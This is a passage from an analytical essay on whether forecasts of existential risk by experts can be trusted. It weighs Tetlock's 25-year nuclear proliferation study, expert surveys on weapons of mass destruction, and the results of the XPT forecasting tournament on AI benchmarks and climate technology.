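Denrell says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to come from luck than skill. That may be true of interest rates and inflation, but three years of data on one profession can't establish it for every field.

Looking only at disasters also distorts formal scoring. Lerch and colleagues warn that under such scoring "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". They simulated a forecaster who makes the best possible prediction and an "extremist" who always adds 2.5 to that prediction. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67). In the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12.

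No prediction of human extinction has come true, so Denrell and Fang's argument applies to AI pessimists only through their earlier successes. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while most of his field thought them a dead end, and their eventual success made him famous. He made a bold bet and was right, but unlike an economist predicting inflation, he helped bring about the result. His success shows great skill as a researcher but is much weaker evidence of skill as a forecaster. Yann LeCun made the same bet and was also right, yet he thinks the risk of extinction from AI is tiny.

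### What do the records of famous forecasters show?

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, is the best-known example of a famous pessimist proved wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The book made him a television celebrity, but deaths on that scale did not occur. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet him that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals' combined price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would. After inflation, all five metals fell in price, although the world's population had grown by more than 800 million, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

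Ehrlich's lost bet with Simon is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than his failed prediction of famine. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Simon may have been right about the long-run trend, but he was lucky with the dates. He was also as confident of growing abundance as Ehrlich was of scarcity, so he was not a cautious fox either.

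In 2016 Hinton made a much-quoted mistake when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals still depended on radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Whatever he meant, he was too confident about how fast AI would change medicine. This might weaken his warnings about AI by suggesting that he expects powerful systems too soon, but it doesn't show that he exaggerates disasters, because he wasn't predicting one.

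Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano are a rare case of two well-known people giving probabilities for the same event. In late 2021 they discussed whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, and Christiano about 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. Taken at face value, these probabilities give Yudkowsky a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano a score of 0.85, where lower is better. Both scores are poor because both men thought the event unlikely, as did the forecasters in the XPT, but Yudkowsky, the more pessimistic of the two about AI, was less wrong.

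Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so a reader who had thought the two men equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress should now put the chance that it is Yudkowsky at about 67%. If no system had reached gold, the same reader should have moved only slightly towards Christiano, to about 52%. A single question can justify a moderate change of mind about who understands the speed of AI progress, but it bears only indirectly on whether AI will kill everyone.

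Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the more pessimistic public voices on AI, published the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. According to the website of his later scenario, *AI 2027*, he correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on AI chip exports. At least one of his predictions was too cautious. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero system placed in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022.

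*AI 2027* (2025) erred in the other direction. In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. By their measures, progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, although most of its qualitative predictions were on track. Forecasters rarely publish such results about themselves, and the group deserves credit for doing so. But the group also chose which predictions to count and how to weigh them. The scenario gave no probability for most of its events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

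These cases point in different directions, and people remember them because they make good stories. A famous forecaster's unremarkable successes don't get retold, and neither do an obscure forecaster's failures. Even a larger collection would mislead if its outcomes depended on one another. Donaldson and colleagues noticed that some politicians scored well mainly because they were Democrats predicting Democratic victories in a year when Democrats won. Many forecasts about AI likewise depend on how fast the technology improves, so someone who gets that right will seem skilled on all of them. If famous experts were right on 55% of yes-or-no questions and obscure ones on 65%, a study would need about 370 independent forecasts from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

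### Overconfidence and gloom

Even if such a study found that famous experts are more overconfident, their estimates of existential risk wouldn't necessarily be too high. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that there are doomster hedgehogs, who think the world is on the edge of apocalypse, and boomster hedgehogs, who are just as sure that things will go well. The blogger Adi Gaskell describes an analysis of 16,559 economic forecasts in which economists were 53% sure on average but right less than a quarter of the time. Their forecasts were not consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

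A very low estimate of risk can be overconfident too, so correcting for overconfidence can raise an estimate as well as lower it. In Tetlock's study, events that experts called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. One simple correction shrinks the logarithm of the odds, which moves every probability towards 50%. If it turns 90% into 70%, it also turns Yudkowsky's 95% into 76% and LeCun's 0.01% into almost 3%. The calculation illustrates how the correction works but is no way to estimate the risk of extinction, because nothing in Tetlock's data justifies extending the correction to such rare events or treating 50% as the neutral value.

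Begley reports that hedgehogs are especially prone to overpredict change, which lends more support to the charge of gloom. They expected the House of Saud to fall and Canada to disintegrate, and extinction would be a far greater change than either. Tetlock agrees that people overpredict change, but only in the short term. Over the long term, he told Knowledge at Wharton, they underpredict it. If that applies to AI, Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years is more likely to be too high than an estimate for the whole century would be.

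## Does specialist knowledge make forecasts more accurate?

In Tetlock's 2005 study, 284 experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields, and specialists were barely more accurate than well-informed outsiders. On questions about political leaders, policies and economic indicators, the specialists had trouble beating the simple assumption that things would keep changing as often as they had in the past. The outsiders also analysed politics and economics for a living, so the result suggests that a serious analyst already has most of the knowledge that helps with such questions, and that a specialist's extra knowledge adds little.

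The average expert in Tetlock's 2005 study predicted slightly better than chance, and only the hedgehogs did worse than chance. Many people remember a harsher finding, that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock helped to spread this image. Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible* quotes an article he co-wrote, which claimed that most experts looking five years ahead do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps". He has since objected to the popular version, which leaves out the "marginally better". In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) write that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The 2005 study had no data on whether forecasting is futile beyond five years.

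The Good Judgment Project's volunteer forecasters did about as well as professional intelligence analysts when both groups used prediction markets, where the price of a contract serves as the group's forecast. That is impressive for amateurs, since the analysts could read classified reports. The popular claim that superforecasters beat the analysts by 30% compares the analysts' market with an algorithm that pooled the volunteers' estimates. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 and concluded that this difference in method explained part of the gap. The project also picked its best forecasters and trained them, so even a clear win wouldn't have shown that the analysts' knowledge was worthless.

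In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople to predict four numbers describing the COVID-19 pandemic's impact by the end of the year. The experts were more accurate, even compared only with laypeople who had scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. But the experts were overconfident. For each number, participants gave a range that was supposed to have a 75% chance of containing the true answer, so a well-calibrated person's ranges would have contained three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8. The experts also substantially underestimated the pandemic's impact, which shows that specialists do not always exaggerate the dangers they study.

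Specialists have done less well against superforecasters. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a study in which academics and superforecasters predicted the effects of economic development programmes after two to nine years. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, although the academics studied such programmes professionally. The superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the true effect. So whether expertise seems to help depends a good deal on whether the experts are compared with the public, other professionals or people chosen for their forecasting skill.

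### A 25-year test

All these forecasts came due within a decade. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reviewed past exercises that looked at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because forecasters had often stated their predictions too vaguely to score. Tetlock had a small set of forecasts precise enough to score, from long-range questions he had put to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 as a sideline to his main study. The last of the 25-year questions came due in 2022, and he and three colleagues scored the answers.

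The main questions were about nuclear proliferation. Participants estimated the chance that each country on a list would officially declare itself a nuclear power, and back this up with at least one verified test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The list had 21 entries each time, including countries suspected of actively pursuing nuclear weapons, such as Pakistan and North Korea, countries that had abandoned weapons programmes, such as Sweden and South Africa, and an entry for terrorist groups. In 1997 Tetlock also asked 40 questions about whether particular countries would lose territory to a secessionist movement or their borders would change.

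He chose these subjects because borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly and for partly known reasons, which gives forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting them. Nobody can name the American president 25 years in advance. Of the listed countries, India and Pakistan became nuclear powers in 1998 and North Korea did in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions resolved as changes, including South Sudan's secession and changes to the border between Russia and Ukraine.

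Participants counted as proliferation specialists in 1988 if they said a good part of their career had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997 they had to rate themselves 4 or 5 out of 5 on the same statement, and were told to do so only if they had written on the subject. Four people qualified in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Nine of the 1997 group qualified as specialists on borders and secession by a similar test. The others were highly educated generalists.

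These were the average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column shows the score of a rule that gave every country the same probability, equal to the share of events that actually happened:

| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | Base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
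| Borders and secession | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The rule had an unfair advantage because it used how often borders changed by 2022, which nobody could have known in 1997. The specialists and the generalists still both beat it in most rows, so long-range forecasting on these subjects was at least possible.

Specialist knowledge helped with forecasts about proliferation but not about borders. Over all three horizons, the proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and the generalists 0.057, where lower is better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that chance would produce such a large difference less than once in a thousand times. The border specialists averaged 0.097, slightly worse than the generalists' 0.092, but that difference could easily have arisen by chance.

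*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three commentaries on the study, measures discrimination separately. It uses the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast for something that happened is higher than a randomly chosen forecast for something that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. On proliferation, the specialists' score fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25 years, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89, so the specialists' lead grew from 0.05 to 0.08. On borders, forecasters' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

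The forecasts for individual countries make the specialists' advantage easier to see. These are the average probabilities for the 25-year horizon:

| Country | Declared and tested | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1998 | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | 2006 | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | no | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | no | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | no | 6% | 14% |
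| South Korea | no | 5% | 10% |
| Taiwan | no | 1% | 7% |

The specialists' probabilities were about 20 percentage points higher than the generalists' for each country that acquired nuclear weapons, and lower for most of the others. By a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations, slightly more than half of the specialists' advantage in accuracy on the 25-year forecasts came from the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons, and the rest came from giving lower probabilities to countries that didn't. Their one conspicuous mistake was thinking that Iran would probably acquire them.

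Averaging several people's forecasts also improved accuracy, most of all for forecasts 25 years ahead, where individual errors were largest. For border changes, the average forecast of generalists was slightly more accurate than that of specialists. Asking more people would have improved these forecasts more than looking for experts.

### How much can so small a study show?

The proliferation result depends on 15 specialists and only three countries that went nuclear. At the five-year horizon it depends on Pakistan alone, because the 1997 survey didn't ask about India, which also held tests within five years. Tetlock and colleagues report that a government acting on any five-year forecast of 30% or more from a specialist would have caught 82% of proliferation events. That 82% is the nine of eleven specialists in 1997 who gave Pakistan at least 30%. The specialists' growing lead is also harder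 to interpret, because the five-year figure measures how well people judged Pakistan, while the 25-year figure also includes India and North Korea.

The chance calculation is also too generous. It treats each combination of country, survey and horizon as a separate question, and six of the resulting 126 questions are about Pakistan. Someone who understood Pakistan's nuclear programme in 1997 would probably have done well at all three horizons, so her three good scores are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A proper test would give a probability higher than one in a thousand, though nobody can tell how much higher without analysing the original data.

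Participants could only choose probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points. Tetlock told them to round down to zero if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. Rounding 3% down to zero hardly affects a Brier score, but it hides the judgements that matter most for extinction. A forecaster who thought Sweden had a 4% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons and one who thought it had a one-in-a-million chance would both have answered zero. The study therefore can't show whether specialists are better than generalists at telling small probabilities apart.

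People also had to answer quickly. Most spent about an hour on the proliferation questions, or around a minute per forecast. Extra time might have helped the specialists more, since they had more to think about, or it might have let the generalists catch up by doing research.

Tetlock and colleagues anticipated the objection that history could easily have gone differently. They rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, and the specialists' lead grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. They then imagined an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also acquired them. Everyone's scores became much worse, but the specialists still led by 0.36. They later wrote that further proliferation would quickly have erased the lead. That is probably true, since the specialists' advantage partly came from giving low probabilities to countries such as Taiwan and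 South Korea.

The bigger worry is the choice of subjects, because Tetlock has compared specialists with generalists on many topics, and specialists will win on some of them by luck. Here they won on proliferation but not on borders, so a sceptic can call the first result a fluke and a defender of expertise can call the second an exception. To settle this, Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two sides design the next study together and say in advance how far each possible result would change their minds. A sceptic might bet that specialists will have no advantage beyond five years, and a defender that they will lead by about 0.2 standard deviations. Each side could also nominate questions it expects the other to find difficult. However, the results of a new 25-year study wouldn't arrive until about 2050.

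### Do experts exaggerate their own field's dangers?

People who distrust pessimistic experts often suspect a conflict of interest, since a specialist in nuclear proliferation gets more funding and attention if proliferation looks likely. Tetlock and his co-authors shared this suspicion. They predicted that specialists would be more accurate than non-specialists, but that too many false alarms about their own subject would reduce their advantage.

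Their data don't support this. The proliferation specialists overestimated the risk by 1 percentage point on average, and the generalists by 3. When specialists put the probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), compared with 45% for generalists (37 of 83). The specialists also missed fewer of the countries that did go nuclear, so they weren't simply more cautious about raising the alarm. On borders, where specialists would supposedly want to predict turmoil, both groups predicted too little change, the specialists by 3 points and the generalists by 2.

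The difference between 1 and 3 points is small enough to be chance, so the study doesn't establish that specialists are less alarmist than generalists. It does give reason to doubt that specialists are much more alarmist. Added up over every entry on the list, the specialists' average 25-year forecasts come to about 3.8 new nuclear powers and the generalists' to about 4.0, compared with a true number of three.

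The specialists were also the calmer group about nuclear war. The 1997 survey asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, and the answers for 50 years, 29% and 30%, were almost the same. The shorter horizons look different:

| Nuclear weapon used within | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
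| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Only the ten-year difference is statistically significant. No such attack happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better at both horizons that have passed.

The agreement at 100 years may be an accident of arithmetic. If the risk stays constant, it accumulates according to the formula

risk over *n* periods = 1 − (1 − risk in one period)ⁿ

A 5% risk per decade adds up to 12% over 25 years and 40% over a century, which is very close to what the specialists said. A 13% risk per decade adds up to 29% over 25 years and 75% over a century, far more than the generalists said. Perhaps the generalists expected the danger to fall, but people commonly raise their estimates too little as the period gets longer. This calculation is crude because it uses group averages. A formal test on the proliferation and border data found no reliable difference between specialists and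 others in how closely they followed the formula.

Giving a disaster a low probability improves a forecaster's score only if the disaster doesn't happen. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had occurred before 2007, the specialists' scores would have averaged 0.85 and the generalists' 0.73, reversing their ranking. Nobody knows whether the world was safe in those years or merely lucky, and the scores don't show which.

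Specialists look more alarmist in other surveys. In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar published the answers of 85 experts on weapons of mass destruction. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) compares those answers with what happened. On average, the experts put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29.2%, of a major biological attack by terrorists at 32.6%, and of a major chemical attack by terrorists at 30.5%. None of these attacks had happened when the paper was published, almost two decades after the survey.

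That sounds damning, but a few very high answers raised the averages, and at least one respondent was certain that a nuclear attack was coming. The medians were 20% for a nuclear attack, 20% for a biological one and 15% for a chemical one. If the three risks were independent, someone who believed those numbers would have expected a 54% chance that nothing would happen:

0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 0.54

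Ten years without any of the three events are therefore only weak evidence against the median expert forecasts. The average forecasts implied about a 33% chance of this outcome, so it is stronger evidence against them, but still not decisive.

The experts' forecasts of proliferation did worse. The median respondent to Lugar's survey expected four new nuclear states within ten years. There was at most one, North Korea, which some respondents may have already counted as a nuclear state. Tetlock's specialists had expected about the same number over 25 years. Tetlock asked about countries one at a time, which may have made people consider how each would build a bomb, whereas Lugar asked for a total.

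Lugar also chose the experts himself, to draw attention to the need for stronger action against proliferation. Of the 132 he approached, 85 took part. He warned that the survey wasn't scientific, but according to Booker and colleagues, most later documents that cite it ignored his warning and took the numbers at face value.

A survey about biological attacks supports the same conclusion. *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014) reports experts' estimates of how likely various groups were to carry out such attacks. According to Clancy, futurists and biosecurity experts gave a range for each group over the years 2013 to 2022. He added up the estimates and got an expected 1.23 attacks from the bottom ends of the ranges, 2.75 from the midpoints and 5.4 from the top ends. The actual number was "apparently 1".

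The midpoints implied almost three times as many attacks as occurred, but a single attack is little evidence against them. If attacks happen independently and the true expected number is 2.75, there is a 24% chance of seeing at most one. Exactly one attack is about twice as likely if the expected number is 1.23 as if it is 2.75. Someone who had thought these two numbers equally plausible should now give 1.23 a probability of about 67%.

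It is also unclear whether these numbers should be added up. Clancy took them from a table in a section of the report headed "Elicitation of Conditional Probabilities". If the experts estimated a group's chance of attacking given some condition, such as having decided to try, the sum would be higher than the number of attacks they expected. START's *Research identifies most likely non state chem bio threats*, an announcement from the research centre that ran the project, describes the project's aim as identifying likely perpetrators. Probabilities can rank dangerous groups well even if the probabilities are all too high.

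The experts' workshop may also have encouraged high estimates, because it included brainstorming and exercises in which they played attackers. People who have just spent hours imagining how a plot could succeed are likely to find it more plausible. In Tetlock's Canadian example, dividing the future into detailed scenarios pushed the total probability well above 100%, and a long list of possible attackers could have a similar effect. This would be a fault in the researchers' method, and it would probably affect generalists' estimates too.

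Clancy counts the biological result slightly in favour of the superforecasters in the XPT, whose median estimate of catastrophic risk fell at roughly the 15th to 20th percentile of the domain experts' estimates. For this and two other reasons, he puts the chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth at about 3 in 4. But the low end of one expert's range reflects that person's uncertainty, which is different from a less worried expert's estimate. The low end would also have been too low for some groups if more of them had attacked.

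Neither Lugar nor Ackerman and colleagues put the same questions to generalists, so their surveys can't show that specialists exaggerate more than other people. Lugar's experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%, which looks high, but Tetlock's generalists gave 13% in 1997, before the September 2001 attacks made terrorism seem a much greater danger. In the one study that included both groups and waited long enough to check their forecasts, the generalists raised more false alarms.

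Specialists were also no more alarmed than generalists in a recent comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert in biosecurity or laboratory biology put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models acquired certain abilities, and the best generalist forecasters gave similar answers. Professional interest can't explain an estimate that outsiders share, though both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

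### When should expertise help?

Commentators on the 25-year study tried to explain why specialist knowledge improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast points to the technical side of proliferation. Someone who follows Iran's nuclear programme in the newspapers will probably misunderstand how far it has got and tend to underestimate how difficult it is to build a weapon. Border disputes require less technical knowledge, so an attentive outsider can follow them almost as well as a specialist.

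Daniel Treisman, whose argument Tetlock and colleagues summarise in their reply, thinks the regularity of causes matters most. Specialists should have an advantage when events follow a pattern that takes study to find, because everyone can predict events with a very simple pattern and nobody can predict events with none. For example, a country that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, engineers, money and a government willing to put up with sanctions. Borders, by contrast, can change because of a civil war, a referendum, an invasion or a treaty, and someone who has studied separatism in Quebec may know little that helps with Sudan.

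Etel Solingen suggested that the generalists were misled by a theory. Many scholars at the time believed that states can rely only on themselves for protection and will therefore seek nuclear weapons if they have threatening neighbours and the means to build a bomb. The country forecasts partly support her. The generalists gave higher probabilities than the specialists to six of the eight non-nuclear states that would be expected to seek nuclear weapons under this theory, with Germany and Iran as the exceptions. But they also gave the other twelve entries on the list an average of 8%, compared with the specialists' 4%. The generalists may just have known less and therefore given middling probabilities to everything.

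The specialists' knowledge may not have been very complicated. Tetlock and colleagues think the answers to four questions about a country might reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts. Does it have an active weapons programme? Does it believe its survival is under threat? Could allies or treaties reassure it? Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help make it give up the programme? A country is dangerous if the answers to the first two are yes and the answers to the last two are no. If they are right, generalists could catch up by using a good checklist, as long as specialists know the subject well enough to write one.

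Specialists also need feedback to improve their forecasts. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and can adjust. A specialist who forecasts rare events over decades may retire before learning whether she was right, so she can gain knowledge throughout her career without her forecasts becoming more accurate. Proliferation specialists at least had previous cases to study, both countries that built nuclear weapons and countries that gave up trying.

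Existential risks meet these conditions to different degrees. Natural outbreaks happen often enough for epidemiologists to learn how diseases spread, which probably helped them forecast COVID-19 more accurately than the public did. There have been very few deliberate biological attacks to learn from, however. Nuclear specialists understand weapons, command systems and past crises, and can study the steps that might lead to a nuclear war. But nobody has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945, so they can't check how often those steps lead to war.

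AI experts get frequent feedback on what AI systems can do, because new ones appear every few months and researchers can compare them with what people expected. They have had no comparable feedback on whether a very capable system would escape human control, or whether people would then survive. The causes of AI risk are also less stable than those in nuclear engineering, where the physics of enriching uranium hasn't changed since the 1940s. An expert's knowledge of today's AI systems may be out of date by the time dangerous ones exist. The case for listening to AI specialists is therefore strongest on technical questions about the near future, and gets weaker with each later step toward extinction.

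This doesn't give generalists the advantage on the later steps, because they haven't had feedback on those steps either. In forecasts about borders, where the specialists' knowledge didn't help, the two groups did about equally well. Those generalists weren't superforecasters, who might have done better than both groups.

At the longest horizons, forecasts may depend more on a person's general outlook than on what they know. Participants in the 1997 survey said whether they thought nuclear deterrence was fragile or robust, and specialists and generalists gave similar answers on average. People who thought it fragile gave higher probabilities of nuclear war. This correlation strengthened from 0.55 for the next ten years to 0.77 for the next hundred, so the share of the variation in forecasts associated with that opinion rose from about 30% to 59%. Between the same two horizons, the gap between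 specialists' and generalists' forecasts shrank from 8 percentage points to 2.

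## Who has been right so far on the tournament's own questions?

Tetlock scored forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead, comparing specialists with educated generalists who hadn't proved themselves as forecasters. The XPT compared specialists with superforecasters. In September 2025 the organisers scored the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Their summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate. Superforecasters may have the better record on geopolitics, but so far they have no lead on the questions closest to existential risk.

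The 38 questions resolved so far covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. They make up about a fifth of the 172 questions the institute counts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains that the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions with dates in 2024 and 2030, so participants had a financial reason to take these questions seriously.

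### How the institute compared forecasters

Errors about the price of hydrogen are in dollars and errors about test scores are in percentage points, so they can't be averaged directly. The institute therefore reports accuracy on a common scale, as the distance from the median XPT participant in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely the participants' scores are spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of participants are within one standard deviation of the middle.

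| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate group in the XPT against the least accurate | 0.18 | A random member of the better group beats a random member of the worse one 55% of the time |
| Educated public against the median XPT participant | 1.82 lower | The public's typical score would be at the 3rd percentile of the XPT |
| Median of the participants' forecasts against individuals | About 1 higher | The median forecast beats about 84% of individuals |

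The 0.18 difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. The public trailed by ten times as much, so both groups knew or did something that educated amateurs didn't.

A scale like this shows who did better than whom but not whether anyone did well. To test that, the institute compared the participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly and kept to their trend.

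The no-change rule can do best on average and still miss the largest changes. For AI, it would have predicted that test scores would stay at their 2022 levels, which was further from the truth than either group's forecasts. So its success doesn't show that people should forecast AI by assuming no change.

Pooling the forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. There was weak evidence that the participants' median forecasts beat the no-change rule, though they didn't beat the trend. Similarly, an earlier review by the prediction platform Metaculus of all its AI questions found that its pooled forecasts robustly outperformed naive baselines. One of its two pooling methods takes a median that accounts for when people made their forecasts, and the other gives more weight to people with better records.

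### AI progress surprised both groups

Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. A fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

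| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

For the benchmarks, the percentages are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached. Both groups gave each of the four outcomes less than a 50% chance, and the superforecasters were further off every time.

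The Brier score hardly registers the difference between two small probabilities. On the Olympiad question, it is 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. The logarithmic score is more sensitive:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower is better here too, and a 50% forecast scores 0.69 whatever happens. The experts' 8.6% scores 2.45 and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 3.77. A forecast of 0% would have received an infinitely bad score, which is harsh but fitting for ruling out an event that can happen.

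One question still proves little, because a low probability can be sensible even when the event occurs. The superforecasters scored 1.32 points worse than the experts on this question. If no AI had won gold by July 2025, they would have scored 0.07 points better, with 0.02 against the experts' 0.09. Twenty similar questions on which the event did not occur would therefore cancel out the 1.32-point loss. If events that the groups rate at 2.3% and 8.6% happen about once in 21 times, neither group's probabilities are better than the other's.

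Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, and how much stronger depends on whether the questions were independent. If they were, multiplying their ratios would give about 65, and a reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress better would then be 98% sure that the experts did. But all four outcomes depended on how fast AI systems were improving, so a forecaster who misjudged that would have missed on every question. If the four are treated as a single question with a typical ratio of 2.8, the reader should be only 74% sure, which is probably closer to the right figure.

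The experts' lead on AI fits what they predicted elsewhere in the tournament. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that AI specialists generally expected AI to reach milestones somewhat sooner than other participants did, and that there was much more agreement about near-term progress than about the risks. Trusting the experts on the speed of AI therefore leaves the larger disagreement, about risk, unresolved.

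### Climate technology disappointed both groups

The superforecasters came closer on two climate technologies: green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, and direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

| In 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

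The superforecasters' forecast for the price of hydrogen was 40% too low, and the experts' was 53% too low. The superforecasters expected plants to capture 32 times as much carbon as they actually did, and the experts expected 60 times as much. The superforecasters did better on both questions, but their carbon capture forecast was still too inaccurate to rely on.

The superforecasters expected less technical progress than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate technology. The near tie between the groups therefore depends partly on which questions the organisers asked. More questions about AI benchmarks would probably have put the experts ahead, while more about carbon capture would have favoured the superforecasters.

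AI experts may have made better predictions because they knew the technology. Or experts may have expected fast progress in both fields, and it happened to come in AI. Results from two fields can't settle which explanation is right, but they are evidence against the idea that experts are pessimistic by temperament, since experts were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

### Were the most accurate forecasters less worried?

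Two groups can be equally accurate on average while the best forecasters in both share a view that the others don't. If the most accurate participants, whichever group they were in, had given low estimates of existential risk, that would have been a reason to prefer low estimates.

The institute divided the participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the quarters' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose views of long-term risk are most credible.

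Sceptics of AI doom therefore can't say that the tournament's better forecasters shared their view, and neither can pessimists, even though the superforecasters did worse on AI.

A correlation near zero in this sample rules out a strong link between measured accuracy and worry. If the calculation included all 169 participants, the margin of error would be about 0.15 in either direction, so the true correlation could be 0.1 or −0.1, but 0.4 would be very unlikely.

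However, 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, and that hides part of any real link:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that reflects lasting skill instead of luck. Suppose it is 30%, which is plausible when so many questions depend on the same trends. A true correlation of 0.5 between skill and worry would then show up as 0.27, which the institute would probably have noticed. A true correlation of 0.27 would show up as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation detectable in a sample of that size.

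Even a link that weak could matter, because estimates of extinction risk vary so much. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, so that an estimate one standard deviation above the middle is about 30 times the middle one. With a correlation of −0.27, a forecaster whose skill is one standard deviation above average would typically give an estimate lower than the average forecaster's by a factor of about 2.5. The tournament's results are consistent with an effect of that size in either direction.

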